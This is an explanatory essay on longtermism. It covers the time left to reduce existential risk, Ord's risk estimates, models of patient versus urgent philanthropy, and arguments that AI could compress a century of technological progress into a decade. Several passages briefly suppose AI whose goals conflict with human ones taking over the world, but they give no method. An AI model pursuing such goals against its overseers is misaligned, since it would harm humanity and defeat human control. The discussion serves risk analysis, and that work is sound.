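# Why longtermist writers think the window for reducing catastrophic risks may be shorter than commonly assumed

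## What the window is and how long it was taken to be

Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. "Long-term" here means thousands or millions of years, rather than the decades planners usually consider. 80,000 Hours' *Longtermism*, an introduction from a careers advice charity, bases the view on three premises: the lives of future people matter, there could be a vast number of them, and people alive today can affect how those lives go. To illustrate the second premise, if eight billion people live in each century for the next 500 million years, about as long as the Earth may stay habitable, then some forty quadrillion people are still to come, and roughly one in five million of them will live in the next hundred years.

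Affecting those lives on purpose is harder. The effects of most actions fade or become untraceable within a few generations. Extinction is permanent, which is why longtermists have focused so much on existential risk. The philosophers Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, define this as the risk of premature human extinction or of another irreversible outcome that is similarly bad. People could survive such an outcome. In an interview with Fitch, Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), gave two examples: a collapse so complete that humanity lives by foraging ever after, and a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and never loses power. A disaster can be enormous without meeting the definition. In his 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord called Covid-19 the biggest pandemic in a hundred years but did not count it as an existential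 risk.

Longtermism does not itself set a deadline for action. Any deadline depends on the window, the period in which deliberate action can still reduce a given risk or change the values that will shape the future. A period of danger is a window only if people can do something about the danger. In *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2020) points out that if the risk of extinction were high and nobody could lower it, the fact would be of historical interest but would not help anyone decide what to do. A well-educated European in 1600 faced about the same chance of an asteroid strike as people do now, but had no window for reducing the risk, because he did not know of it and could have done nothing about it. The window exists today because astronomers can look for large asteroids and NASA has been testing ways to deflect them.

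### A few centuries, or one

Writers who estimated the length of humanity's decisive period usually put it at centuries. Derek Parfit, the British moral philosopher, wrote in 1984 that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". In 2011 he wrote that we live "during the hinge of history", and that if people act wisely over the next few centuries, humanity will survive its most dangerous period and could go on to spread through the galaxy. MacAskill, who collected these passages, observes that Parfit asserted the claim in print without arguing for it. In a 2015 talk, Parfit did offer one argument, that an asteroid could wipe out a species that lives on one planet, so the danger eases once people live on several.

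An essay in Common Dreams (2021) interprets Parfit's few centuries as the time people may need before they can live independently of the Earth. It compares this with a shorter estimate from the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky, who sees a good chance that the settlement of the galaxy will begin this century.

The picture of a dangerous passage with safety on the far side comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. In 1994 he imagined civilisations on many planets discovering science and then, "in a flash", making devices that could alter a whole world. Some set limits on themselves and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish. Sagan's passage has no number of years in it. MacAskill supplies one when he restates the idea as a hypothesis about our own case: existential risk is unusually high now, and within a few centuries it will fall, because wisdom catches up with technology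 or because people have spread to other planets. (Whether it would really fall is a separate dispute.)

Ord calls this period the "precipice" and dates it from the invention of nuclear weapons. In Oxford Alumni's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*, he puts the chance that humanity does not get through the next hundred years at about one in six. The largest risk is AI whose goals conflict with human ones, at one in ten, followed by pandemics at one in 30, and nuclear war and climate change at one in 1,000 each. These are his best guesses, mostly rounded to the nearest factor of ten, and when he revisited them in 2024 he thought none had changed much. They assume that humanity responds seriously to the risks. He wrote in the book that the total would be about twice as high without that response.

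Parfit's span follows from Ord's figure. At a risk of one in six per century, the chance of lasting four centuries is (5/6)⁴, or 48%, so a species running that risk either reduces it within a few centuries or probably does not survive. This is an upper limit on how long the danger can last, but it is easy to misread as the time available to act. The century in "one in six over the coming century" can be misread in the same way, though it is a unit of measurement, like the hour in miles per hour.

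The window as a whole was commonly assumed to last centuries, while human-level AI was thought to be closer but still decades away. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave human-level machine intelligence a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century. Before ChatGPT came out in 2022, a "short" forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work) was ten to twenty years, and a "long" one meant no sign of it for at least thirty. Ord recalls this older usage in *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026), citing the policy researcher Helen Toner.

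### Three lengths of time

The question "How long do we have?" can refer to when a danger will arrive, when values will settle, or how long action can still have an effect. Writers often give one answer to all three, though the answers can be decades apart.

Most forecasts are about when a danger will arrive. For AI, these are called timelines, and they estimate when it will reach a specified level of capability. Ord's timelines are for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038. His 80% range runs from three years to a hundred, and he thinks everyone's range should be about that broad.

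The window for improving humanity's values could close at a different time from the window for preventing catastrophes. MacAskill describes a view on which some future technology will let the people or machines in charge at the time keep their values in force indefinitely, which longtermists call lock-in. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a totalitarian world government that uses advanced technology to stay in power permanently. Lock-in could happen without any deaths, so anyone hoping to improve what humanity cares about would have only until then, even if no catastrophe ever came.

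Measures to reduce a risk take time to work. If a danger arrives in T years and a measure takes L years to have its effect, work on the measure has to start within T − L years. Ord applies this to writing a book, which he estimates takes about five years from plan to impact. He puts the chance of transformative AI arriving within those five years at one in five, so he reduces the expected value of a new book by only a fifth. Other projects take longer. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe, who was trying to found a field called AI governance, Ord did not know what the term meant. Ten years later, the field had hundreds of practitioners.

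L is not fixed either. Ord recalls that before Covid-19, the fastest vaccine ever had taken ten years to develop, and experts expected this one to take at least a couple. Several were ready within a year. Political will was less helpful. In his account, people united against a common threat, but old divisions returned after a few months. Anything that depended on that unity had to be done in those months, no matter how long the virus kept spreading.

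### Early timelines and fast takeoff

A single arrival date for AI conflates the timeline with takeoff speed. The timeline is the time until AI reaches some milestone, such as doing AI research without human help. Takeoff speed is how fast its abilities grow after that, perhaps as far as superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human at nearly all cognitive work. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, covers only timelines.

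The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) estimates when takeoff will start separately from how long it will last. Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, gave mid-2032 as his median date for an "automated coder", a system able to replace the entire coding staff of a project building AGI. He put the chance of superintelligence within one year of that date at 30%, and within three years at 60%. In the model's runs, takeoff sometimes lasts months and sometimes stalls until more computing power becomes available. About three months later, in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. Such a change brings the expected start of takeoff closer but leaves open how long takeoff will last.

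Suppose superintelligence arrives in 2040, and AI takes over AI research in either 2030 or 2039. Researchers and governments would have ten years to study and regulate systems close to the dangerous kind in the first case, a slow takeoff, but only one year in the second, a fast takeoff. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues for a slow takeoff because a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening and put rules in place.

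An earlier start to takeoff can shorten the window even if takeoff is no faster, and a faster takeoff can shorten it even if it starts no earlier. If AI takes over research in 2028, any safeguard needed by then must be ready in about two years, however slow the takeoff. If takeoff lasts one year, any safeguard that nobody can design without seeing the systems must be ready within that year, even if takeoff begins in 2060.

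### The same risk on different schedules

Ord's one in six also shows why the size of a risk is a poor guide to the time left. The useful quantity is the hazard rate, the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate h is constant over a century and the total risk is one in six, then (1 − h)¹⁰⁰ = 5/6, so h is about 0.18% a year. If the same total risk is spread evenly over ten years, then (1 − h)¹⁰ = 5/6, so h is about 1.8% a year.

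Now add an imaginary safeguard that takes five years to build and removes all the risk that remains once it is finished.

| When the one-in-six risk falls | Hazard rate | Chance of catastrophe before the safeguard is ready | Share of the total risk it can still remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over 100 years | 0.18% a year | 0.9% | 95% |
| All in the next 10 years | 1.8% a year | 8.7% | 48% |
| All in the last 10 years of the century | zero for 90 years, then 1.8% a year | 0% | 100% |

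The total risk is one in six in every row. If the builders start ten years late, the safeguard still removes 84% of the risk when the risk is evenly spread, but none of it when the risk all falls in the next decade. The delay makes no difference when the danger comes at the end of the century, so a concentrated risk is a reason to hurry only if it falls early.

The most accurate row depends on the kind of risk. In an interview with Ord, Fitch used a distinction between state risks, which last as long as humanity stays in some condition, and transition risks, which come with passing from one condition to another. An even spread over time is a fair first guess for a state risk such as living with nuclear arsenals. AI makes up about three fifths of Ord's total, and its risk is more plausibly concentrated in the years when the technology arrives. Nobody knows which years those are, so a forecaster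 with a range as wide as Ord's has to spread the concentrated risk over many possible dates. The resulting forecast falls somewhere between the first two rows, with a fair amount of probability on dates much later than either row would suggest for a concentrated risk.

### Patient and urgent longtermism

Patient longtermism is the view that the decisive moments probably lie well ahead, so the main task now is to build up resources and knowledge. Urgent longtermism is the view that the present is an unusually good time to influence the long-term future. In the conversation *Benjamin Todd on varieties of longtermism* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020), Todd, then head of 80,000 Hours, explained that the two views differ on whether the most influential moments fall within the next few decades or later.

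Todd agreed that someone can believe existential risk is high now and still be a patient longtermist, if they expect it to be as high or higher in a few hundred years, or expect later generations to understand it better. He credited MacAskill with three conditions that can make a moment influential: real scope for events to go differently, some ability to change them, and knowledge of what to do. Todd added that someone without that knowledge could still think the first two conditions justify urgency. The EA Forum's *Urgent Longtermism* divides urgent longtermism into a broad form, for people who think the time is pivotal but are unsure which events will matter, and a targeted form, for people who think they know.

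According to 80,000 Hours' *The emerging school of patient longtermism* (2020), most longtermists give some credence to both the case for spending now and the case for saving and investing, and even those who take the second seriously would spend part of their resources straight away, usually on AI safety and other work to reduce existential risk.

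## Why some longtermists think there is time to wait

The case for waiting begins with how long the future may be. If civilisation lasts a billion years, a donor who waits two centuries gives up 0.00002% of the time they hope to influence. By then, whoever spends the money should have far more of it and know better how to use it. MacAskill thinks this creates a presumption in favour of investing, which the case for acting now has to overcome. He counts recruiting others with the same aims as a form of investing, because it also builds up resources for later.

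### What makes a time influential

The presumption fails if the present offers opportunities too good to pass up. To compare opportunities at different times, MacAskill uses a measure he calls influentialness, which is how much expected good a unit of resources does when spent directly at a given time.

On this definition, people can be influential without changing anything, because it counts what they could do. MacAskill's example is someone in 1910 who knows what Hitler will become and has a chance to talk him out of politics, but doesn't take it. Influence also depends on knowledge. A hunter-gatherer who could have shaped the whole human future, but had no way of knowing that, lived at a pivotal time but had little influence in this sense. The definition excludes returns on investment, because otherwise earlier people would nearly always count as more influential, since they could invest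 their money and pass on a larger sum to whoever had the best opportunities.

MacAskill fits the concept into a model of philanthropic timing by Philip Trammell, an economist then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. In the model, the good a donor does in a given year is s × u(x), where x is the amount spent, u(x) rises with x but with diminishing returns, and s is a scale factor for the opportunities of the time. MacAskill calls s "influentialness" because he thought Trammell's word, "hingeyness", sounded unserious. Spending later can do more good even if s is lower then, provided the fund has grown enough to make up for it.

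### Two centuries of returns

A fund earning a real return of 5% a year grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. Because the world would also be richer by then, MacAskill also estimates the fund's share of the world economy, which grows about sevenfold if the return is one percentage point higher than economic growth. The smaller number is the better guide for anything people compete over, such as political influence.

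These figures would mean little if doing good became more expensive just as fast. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), Trammell argued that it does not, because most people are impatient. Suppose improving someone's life by a given amount will cost 4% more next year. People who cared equally about both years would want a 4% return to invest their money until then. Most people would rather have good things sooner, so they want more, perhaps 6%, and a donor without that preference gains two percentage points a year on the cost of doing good. Land prices reflect the same impatience. A hundred-year lease costs about 90% of the price of owning the land outright, so a patient buyer can have the land from year 100 onwards for the other 10%.

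Trammell also tested the argument on a deliberately unfavourable case. In this scenario, nobody is poor 279 years from now, and the only people left to help are ordinary investors in rich countries, who are 250 times richer than such investors are today. A fund growing at 4.4% a year would be about 165,000 times larger by then. On utilitarian assumptions, giving it to those investors would add more welfare than giving the original sum to the world's poorest people now. The result depends on money still adding at least a little to welfare at levels of wealth nobody has experienced, and it does not hold for anyone who gives extra moral weight to the badly off.

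Yarrow Bouchard, in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* (2025), objects that the recipients could invest the money themselves. If a donor gives poor people $10 billion today and they put it in an index fund earning 7%, they will have $8.68 trillion in a century, the same amount the donor would have had by waiting. Trammell answers that they would save too little of it. That follows from his premise about impatience, but it also means the donor is overriding the recipients' preference for having the money sooner.

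Longtermists face a further difficulty because the price they care about is that of reducing existential risk, and *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* concedes that no simple model or empirical finding shows how that price changes over time. In *Patient vs urgent longtermism has little direct bearing on giving now vs later*, Owen Cotton-Barratt doubts, for his own reasons, that the investment argument applies straightforwardly to longtermist giving.

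In *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, Trammell (2020) considered efforts to improve welfare both soon and in the long term, and concluded that on standard assumptions patient donors should invest most of their resources in most circumstances. The case for investing is stronger when other donors are less patient, because those donors will fund present work anyway. In the simplest versions of a model Trammell published in 2021, patient donors spend nothing at first and impatient donors spend nothing later.

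The waits can be very long. In *The case for ignoring the world's current problems*, on the EA Forum, Trammell answered questions about the interview. He considered a patient donor and an impatient one who start with equal funds and are the only two interested in a narrow cause. He thought the patient donor should begin spending after about fifty years, and that a donor who wants to raise human consumption in general should wait perhaps a thousand. He added that such a donor would "probably never make it", but that waiting still had the highest expected welfare.

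### Later donors should know more

Besides the argument about money, MacAskill argues that influentialness has been rising, mainly because knowledge has grown, and infers by induction that it should keep rising.

MacAskill thinks we should clearly prefer that a well-educated European in 1600 had passed his money on to us rather than spent it himself. Such a person believed that witches could summon storms and that mice came into being in piles of straw. He also regarded slavery as natural, and his ideas about which causes deserved money would have been similarly bad. The case is less clear for someone in 1920 or 1970, when people could already foresee some risks from new technology. But scientists did not develop the idea of a nuclear winter until the 1980s, and population ethics, the study of how to value lives that may or may not come to exist, became a serious field only after Parfit's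 book of 1984. People today presumably have similar gaps in their knowledge. MacAskill mentions that nobody knows how large a disaster civilisation could recover from, or has a good theory of how to value a tiny chance of an enormous benefit.

He quantifies the value of better judgement. Suppose a donor has a 60% chance of choosing the right use for some money, and a later person has an 80% chance. The right choice produces one unit of value and a wrong one produces nothing. The expected value is 0.6 if the donor spends the money and 0.8 if the later person does, so the donor should be willing to give up as much as 0.2 units of value to pass the money on. The later person may also have different options. If the donor's best option is worth 1, and the later person's best option is equally likely to be worth 2 or 0.5, the later person's expected value is 1.25 and the donor should wait. If the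 chance of the better option is only 10%, the later person's expected value is 0.65 and the donor should spend.

Howie Lempel, one of the interviewers, was less sure that earlier donors should have waited. A philanthropist of the 1950s or 1960s with a global outlook might well have worked on preventing nuclear war or eradicating smallpox, and both look like good choices now. Trammell had already warned that it is easy to see in hindsight who was right, but that donors today cannot tell whether they are right. But he agreed with Lempel that there were arguments on both sides.

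The induction has a bigger gap, which is that in every past case the window stayed open and there was someone to pass the money on to. The growth of knowledge since 1600 is good evidence that later donors will choose better if they still have a choice, but it is very little evidence that they will have one. MacAskill accepts that waiting has a limit, because learning will eventually slow and each generation that waits has less future left to influence. He thought the limit was a long way off, partly because he argued separately, from base rates, that our time is unlikely to be unusually decisive. He later changed his mind about that argument.

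Even Ord, who thinks our time is among the most influential there will ever be, wrote in a comment on Todd's essay about patient longtermism that he was very sympathetic to the approach. He thought the key period had already lasted 75 years and could last a small number of centuries, so more important times could still be a hundred years away. Trammell makes the same point about Parfit's "next few centuries". If the present were the start of a 400-year period in which every year mattered equally, he would still invest, and spend the much larger fund around year 350. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, he thought patient donors should probably keep waiting, since most of the damage would fall within a few years and governments were willing to spend money on such a crisis.

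### What a closing window does to the return

The advice to spend in year 350 of a 400-year plateau depends on knowing that the plateau will last that long. If the window might close in any year, the donor has to multiply the fund's growth by the chance of still being able to use it. One unit invested at 5% grows to 1.63 in ten years. If the window has a chance h of closing each year, the unit's expected value after n years is (1.05 × (1 − h))ⁿ. The table assumes that the money is worthless once the window closes and that opportunities are equally good until then.

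| Yearly chance that the window closes | Chance it is still open after 10 years | Expected worth of one unit after 10 years | Expected worth after 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1.63 | 17,300 |
| 1% | 90% | 1.47 | 2,300 |
| 4.8% | 61% | 1.00 | 1 |
| 10% | 35% | 0.57 | 0.00001 |

Waiting does more good than spending now if the annual rate is below about 4.8%, and the longer the wait, the greater the gain. Above that rate, each year of waiting loses value. Better judgement raises this threshold but doesn't remove it. If ten years of learning raised the chance of choosing rightly from 60% to 80%, each unit spent would do a third more good. That would raise the value of waiting from 1.47 to 1.96 in the 1% case, but only from 0.57 to 0.76 in the 10% case.

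Ord's one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years is equivalent to about 4.4% a year. If its arrival closed the window, a unit invested at a 5% return for those five years would have an expected value of 1.02, almost the same as today. His estimate was not about closure, and some useful work might still be possible after such AI arrived, but the comparison shows that a small annual chance of closure can cancel most of a 5% return.

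If what counts is the donor's share of the economy, an even smaller yearly chance that the window closes is enough to cancel the gain from waiting. The economist Robin Hanson, who was writing about patient longtermism by 2011 according to 80,000 Hours, has proposed a simple test for saving, which is whether the interest rate is higher than the growth rate. If it is one percentage point higher, as in MacAskill's sevenfold example, a 1% yearly chance of closure cancels the gain.

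Trammell replies that if everyone knew of a 1% yearly risk of extinction, investors would demand a return about one percentage point higher. This would offset the risk, and the patient donor would still benefit from other people's impatience. The reply works only for dangers that investors recognise and care about. Trammell himself thinks interest rates did not rise much during the Cuban missile crisis because people did not know how risky it was. And if a lock-in of values left shareholders as rich as before, they would have no reason to demand a higher return, even though a longtermist who had invested in order to change those values could no longer do so.

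He also argues that uncertainty favours investing. Over a century, an even chance of earning nothing or 10% a year multiplies the original sum by about 6,900 on average, against about 130 for a certain 5%, because the higher return compounds. The same reasoning applies to the window. If the yearly chance of closure is either 1% or 10% throughout, with equal probability, one unit invested at 5% has an expected worth of about 1,160 after 200 years. At a steady 5.5% chance of closure, the average of the two, it would be 0.2.

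Nearly all of that 1,160 comes from the possibility that the window stays open for a long time. The chance that it is still open after 200 years is only about 7%, so a donor who follows the advice will probably find that it has closed. Lempel also pointed out that when everything goes well, the fund is already enormous and another dollar matters least. Trammell agreed that the model should account for this, but thought uncertainty about how fast returns diminish also favours waiting, since most of the value lies in cases where they diminish slowly.

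### Losing the money, or the purpose

A fund can fail while the window is open. Governments may seize it (expropriation), or the people in charge may stop caring about what the founder wanted (value drift). After what he called a cursory look at foundations and other institutions of the past thousand years, Trammell very tentatively estimated the combined rate of these failures at 0.5% a year for institutions that had clear values and were meant to last. Such institutions survived for about 200 years before drifting, as when some medieval religious orders that had taken vows of poverty had palaces two centuries later.

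At that rate, the ten-year figure in the 1% row falls only from 1.47 to 1.40, though the 200-year figure falls from 2,300 to about 850. Individuals do much worse. In *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* (2020), Michael Dickens found that surveys of people in effective altruism, the movement many longtermists belong to, suggested a drift rate of around 10% a year. A person who plans to save for ten years and then give is therefore in the bottom row of the table even if the window never closes. Outright seizure looks rare by comparison. Of 23 major countries, only Russia and China had a nationwide expropriation between 1900 and 2018, or about 0.05% a year.

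Dickens suggests spreading the money among people and countries, so that only part of it would be lost if one country had a revolution or one donor had a change of heart. Trammell also prefers many modest funds to one giant one, which a government might be tempted to seize. He cites the waqfs, charitable endowments under Islamic law that came to own well over a tenth of the economy in places such as Egypt and the Ottoman Empire. They carried out their founders' wishes for a long time, until expropriation or the First World War ended them. An American named Holdeen set up a trust to pay out in a thousand years, but his children sued and got the money, arguing in part that the trust would otherwise take over the world. Some drift is welcome, however, because a fund that could never change its rules would preserve its founder's mistakes along with his aims. The Rhodes scholarships, for example,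 were originally for white men only.

Closure, seizure and drift all add to the discount rate used to decide how much to spend. In the standard model Dickens uses, a sole funder should spend a fraction (rη − r + δ)/η of the fund each year, where r is the return, δ is the discount rate and η measures how fast returns to spending diminish. When η is 1, meaning that each doubling of spending adds the same amount of good, the fraction is δ. A donor who expects a 1% chance of closure and 0.5% of losses each year should then spend 1.5% of the fund annually and let the rest grow. With a 10% chance of closure, the figure is 10.5%, and a fund earning 5% shrinks. The formula assumes a constant δ, so it does not cover a donor who expects the danger to be concentrated in a few years.

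In 2019, Trammell made an exception for people who expect advanced AI soon. He said that if transformative AI is coming within a decade or so, there is an important and fleeting opportunity to spend. If it is further off, he thought the answer was unclear, since AI might also raise the return on savings or help institutions stay faithful to their founders for a very long time. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an automated coder is now mid-2028.

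According to Manifund, MacAskill has since argued that large donors should invest now and give during the intelligence explosion, the very rapid growth in AI capability that may follow once AI does most of the work of improving AI. Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* lists value drift and crowding out by new money among the considerations against waiting. Donors would wait years instead of centuries, which is too short for a 5% return to add much. The advice therefore depends on donors finding much higher returns or having far better ways to spend the money during the explosion.

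## How AI could bring a century of technology in a decade

MacAskill's newer advice to donors assumes that technological progress is about to speed up enormously. He and Fin Moorhouse, a colleague at Forethought, make the case for this in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They argue that AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably bring a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten. They call such a large and sustained rise in the rate of progress a technology explosion.

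Some longtermist writers argue that technological progress depends on how much research effort goes into it. Human research effort grows slowly and AI research effort grows very fast, so once AI effort matches human effort, the combined total starts to grow at close to the AI rate. They conclude that this is enough to fit a century of progress into a decade, even after a large allowance for diminishing returns.

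AI could suddenly overtake humans in the amount of research it does. Suppose it does 1% as much as humans, and its effort grows 25-fold a year, roughly the rate "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" estimates. After one year it would do a quarter as much as humans, and after two years about six times as much.

### Research effort, human and artificial

The world's research workforce grows by about 4% a year, doubling about every 18 years. That rate cannot last, because the human population grows by only about 1% a year and its growth is slowing.

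MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort as the number of remote human researchers who would contribute as much. The number rises when AI becomes cheaper to run and when companies have more computers to run it on. In early 2025 they thought running costs were falling about tenfold a year. GPT-3.5 had cost $20 per million tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and write) in late 2022, and less than three years later a better model cost about four cents. Computing capacity for running AI was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together, the two trends would let companies run 25 times as many AI researchers of the same ability each year. The estimate is low in one respect, because it assumes companies would use every gain from better training to run more copies, when they might do better with fewer, smarter ones.

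A 25-fold rise in a year is growth of 2,400%, so MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI effort as growing 600 times faster than human effort. Comparing doubling times gives a smaller but still very large ratio. At that rate, AI effort doubles about every two and a half months, some 80 times as often as human effort.

These inputs are now out of date. In early 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that better algorithms were making training about three times as efficient each year. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use a newer estimate in which software improvements double training efficiency every 4.5 months, or a little over sixfold a year. They also cite evidence that the price of a given capability falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the capability, partly because of better hardware.

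*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a much slower rate for algorithms. It reports that the computation needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, at predicting text fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. The paper says a fuller account would include what models can do beyond that. The true rate is therefore uncertain by a factor of two or more per year, but even the slower figure matches the 2.5-fold annual gain that MacAskill and Moorhouse assume in their conservative case.

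The estimated starting number of AI researchers has also grown. They imagined 100,000 at expert level, against roughly ten million human researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing capacity to generate about ten trillion tokens a day, and that AI uses about 500,000 tokens on work that would take a human researcher a day. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, with a tenfold allowance for error either way. If an expert-level system cost no more to run than current systems, a single company could match the human total almost as soon as it had such a system, by devoting its computing capacity to research. Current systems are not yet at expert level, but at Anthropic, AI did 26% of research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

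### The idea production function

Doubling the number of researchers does not double the rate of progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this with an idea production function, a formula economists use to relate research effort to technological progress:

growth rate of A = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, which economists measure by how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. S is research effort, and α is a constant for how productive research is overall. The exponents λ and β represent two kinds of diminishing returns.

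λ covers the "stepping on toes" effect. People who do research at the same time often duplicate each other's work, so when λ is 0.75, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only about 30 times faster. β covers the "fishing out" effect. People find the easy ideas first, and each further advance takes more work. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated that the effective number of researchers rose about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020, while the rate of progress stayed roughly constant.

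MacAskill and Moorhouse take λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 from Bloom's work. The value of β is estimated from historical data, but it depends on the value of λ, which is closer to an assumption because the two effects are hard to separate. Crowding might also affect AI less than it affects people. One study they cite attributes about half of the apparent effect to a decline in researchers' average ability as the profession grew, and copies of an AI system would not get worse as they multiplied.

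When research effort grows steadily, technology settles into steady growth too. The growth rate of A stays constant only if the rise in S^λ cancels the fall in A^(−β), which happens when λ times the growth rate of S equals β times the growth rate of A. If effort grows by 4% a year, technology grows by 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4 = 1.25% a year. A century at that rate raises A about 3.5-fold, and in the argument "a century of progress" means an increase of this size.

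To fit the same rise into ten years, A has to grow by 12.5% a year. Getting up to that speed takes 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, times as much research effort as now. Effort then has to grow by 40% a year, ten times its present rate, to hold the speed as ideas get harder to find. Ten years at 40% is about 29-fold, and 21.5 × 29 comes to roughly 620. MacAskill and Moorhouse round this to a 600-fold rise in research effort over the decade. (It has nothing to do with the 600 in their comparison of growth rates.)

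In practice, effort would rise gradually rather than jump 21.5-fold overnight, so it would have to end higher to make up for the slow start. They estimate that this would require growth of around 100% a year, or about 1,000-fold in a decade. Solving the equation for continuous growth gives somewhat more, about 120% a year or 2,700-fold in a decade.

Their conservative case has far more growth than either. It assumes that AI matches the human total only after power shortages have stopped training runs from growing, and that AI does not speed up its own improvement. Each year, algorithms still become 2.5 times as efficient and the computing capacity for running AI still doubles. Research effort then grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade, which they calculate would bring more than 300 years of progress. In their aggressive case, effort grows 25-fold a year.

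The table shows the equation's solution for each growth rate, assuming effort grows continuously from today's level. The result for the conservative case is slightly below theirs.

| Growth in research effort | Rise over ten years | Progress in ten years, at today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| 4% a year (humans only) | 1.5-fold | 10 years |
| 2.2-fold a year | 2,700-fold | 100 years |
| Fivefold a year (conservative case) | 10 million-fold | 280 years |
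| 25-fold a year (aggressive case) | 100 trillion-fold | 660 years |

Returns diminish so steeply that the aggressive case, which ends with ten million times as much effort as the conservative one, brings only about 2.4 times as much progress. But effort grows so much that even if it doubled only half as often as in the conservative case, the decade would still bring a century of progress.

Research also needs laboratories, equipment and time for experiments, which extra thinking can only partly replace. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the required increase in effort to 10,000-fold, and still consider a century in a decade more likely than not if developers keep scaling up AI without an agreement to slow down. They expect the fastest progress in fields such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and slower progress in drug development and particle physics.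 One of their replies to the problem of slow experiments is that a few very fast fields can make up for the rest, because overall progress is an average across fields. This reply is less convincing for risk, which depends on which fields advance. Five centuries of progress in mathematics and none in biology might average out to a century of progress without giving anyone a new pathogen.

### A less favourable model

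The most doubtful part of the derivation is the term S^λ. With λ at 0.75, each tenfold increase in effort makes progress 5.6 times faster at a given level of technology, whether the workforce grows from ten million to a hundred million or from a trillion to ten trillion. Trammell suggested that this might not hold. A fast-growing population of AI researchers would first do the work it could divide up. The remaining work would mostly be experiments that have to happen one after another, and adding researchers would do little to speed those up.

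In a note, MacAskill and Moorhouse credit Trammell with the point and give an alternative formula:

growth rate of A = θ · ln(S)

θ is a constant and ln is the natural logarithm. In this formula, a tenfold increase in effort adds a fixed amount to the rate of progress instead of multiplying it. They choose the units of S so that a 1% rise in effort today makes progress 0.75% faster, as in the main model, which means that ln(S) is now 4/3. A ten million-fold rise in effort adds 16.1 to this and takes ln(S) to about 17.5, so progress becomes 13 times faster. From a starting rate of 1.5% a year, that gives 19.6%.

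A thirteenfold speed-up may not be enough to fit a century of progress into a decade. The formula leaves out the fishing-out effect, and MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the case is no longer clear, especially once that effect is restored. Progress also reaches 13 times today's rate only at the end of the decade. If effort grows fivefold each year, the average over the ten years is about seven times today's rate, for a total of 70 years of progress. Restoring the fishing-out effect at β = 2.4 reduces the total to below 40 years. In the aggressive case, the total is about 130 years before that correction and about 50 after it.

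The choice of formula changes the conservative estimate from nearly 300 years of progress to fewer than 40. Historical data can't settle which formula is right, because they cover only a twentyfold increase in researchers, while the argument concerns increases by factors of thousands or millions. The logarithmic formula cannot describe the past century, since it implies negative progress at the research effort of 1930, but it might still apply far above the present scale. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about the standard models, which economists have tested only against growth of a few percent a year.

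Trammell developed the idea in a 2026 paper on the limits to doing research in parallel. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that the conventional approach is to infer from historical growth rates whether self-improving AI will take off. A limit on parallel research adds another unknown to that inference.

Even if AI brought forty years of progress in a decade instead of a hundred, technology would advance at four times today's pace. A treaty or safety test needed before a new technology arrived would have to be ready in a quarter of the time it has now, so the window for reducing risks could still shrink considerably.

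### When AI improves AI

Research effort could grow faster than in the conservative case if AI took over the work of improving AI. Better software would make AI systems better at research, and they would then write even better software. This could happen without any new chips, and MacAskill and Moorhouse call it a software feedback loop. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill consider two further loops, through better chip technology and through the production of more chips. The software loop could start first, because companies can use an improved system for research almost immediately, while new chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

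Many technologies help to improve themselves without taking off. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914, the first commercially successful plain-paper photocopier, released in 1959. It saved researchers trips to the library and presumably helped Xerox's own engineers design the next photocopier a little faster, but the effect died out almost at once. For software to take off, each doubling of research effort has to at least double the quality of the software, and this has to hold over many doublings.

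The ratio λ/β, which economists call r, is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of research effort. In the model of technology as a whole, r is 0.75/2.4, or about 0.3, so doubling the level of technology takes more than three doublings of effort. If AI does all the research on AI software, each improvement adds enough to the workforce to make the next one come sooner when r is above 1, but takes longer than the last when r is below 1.

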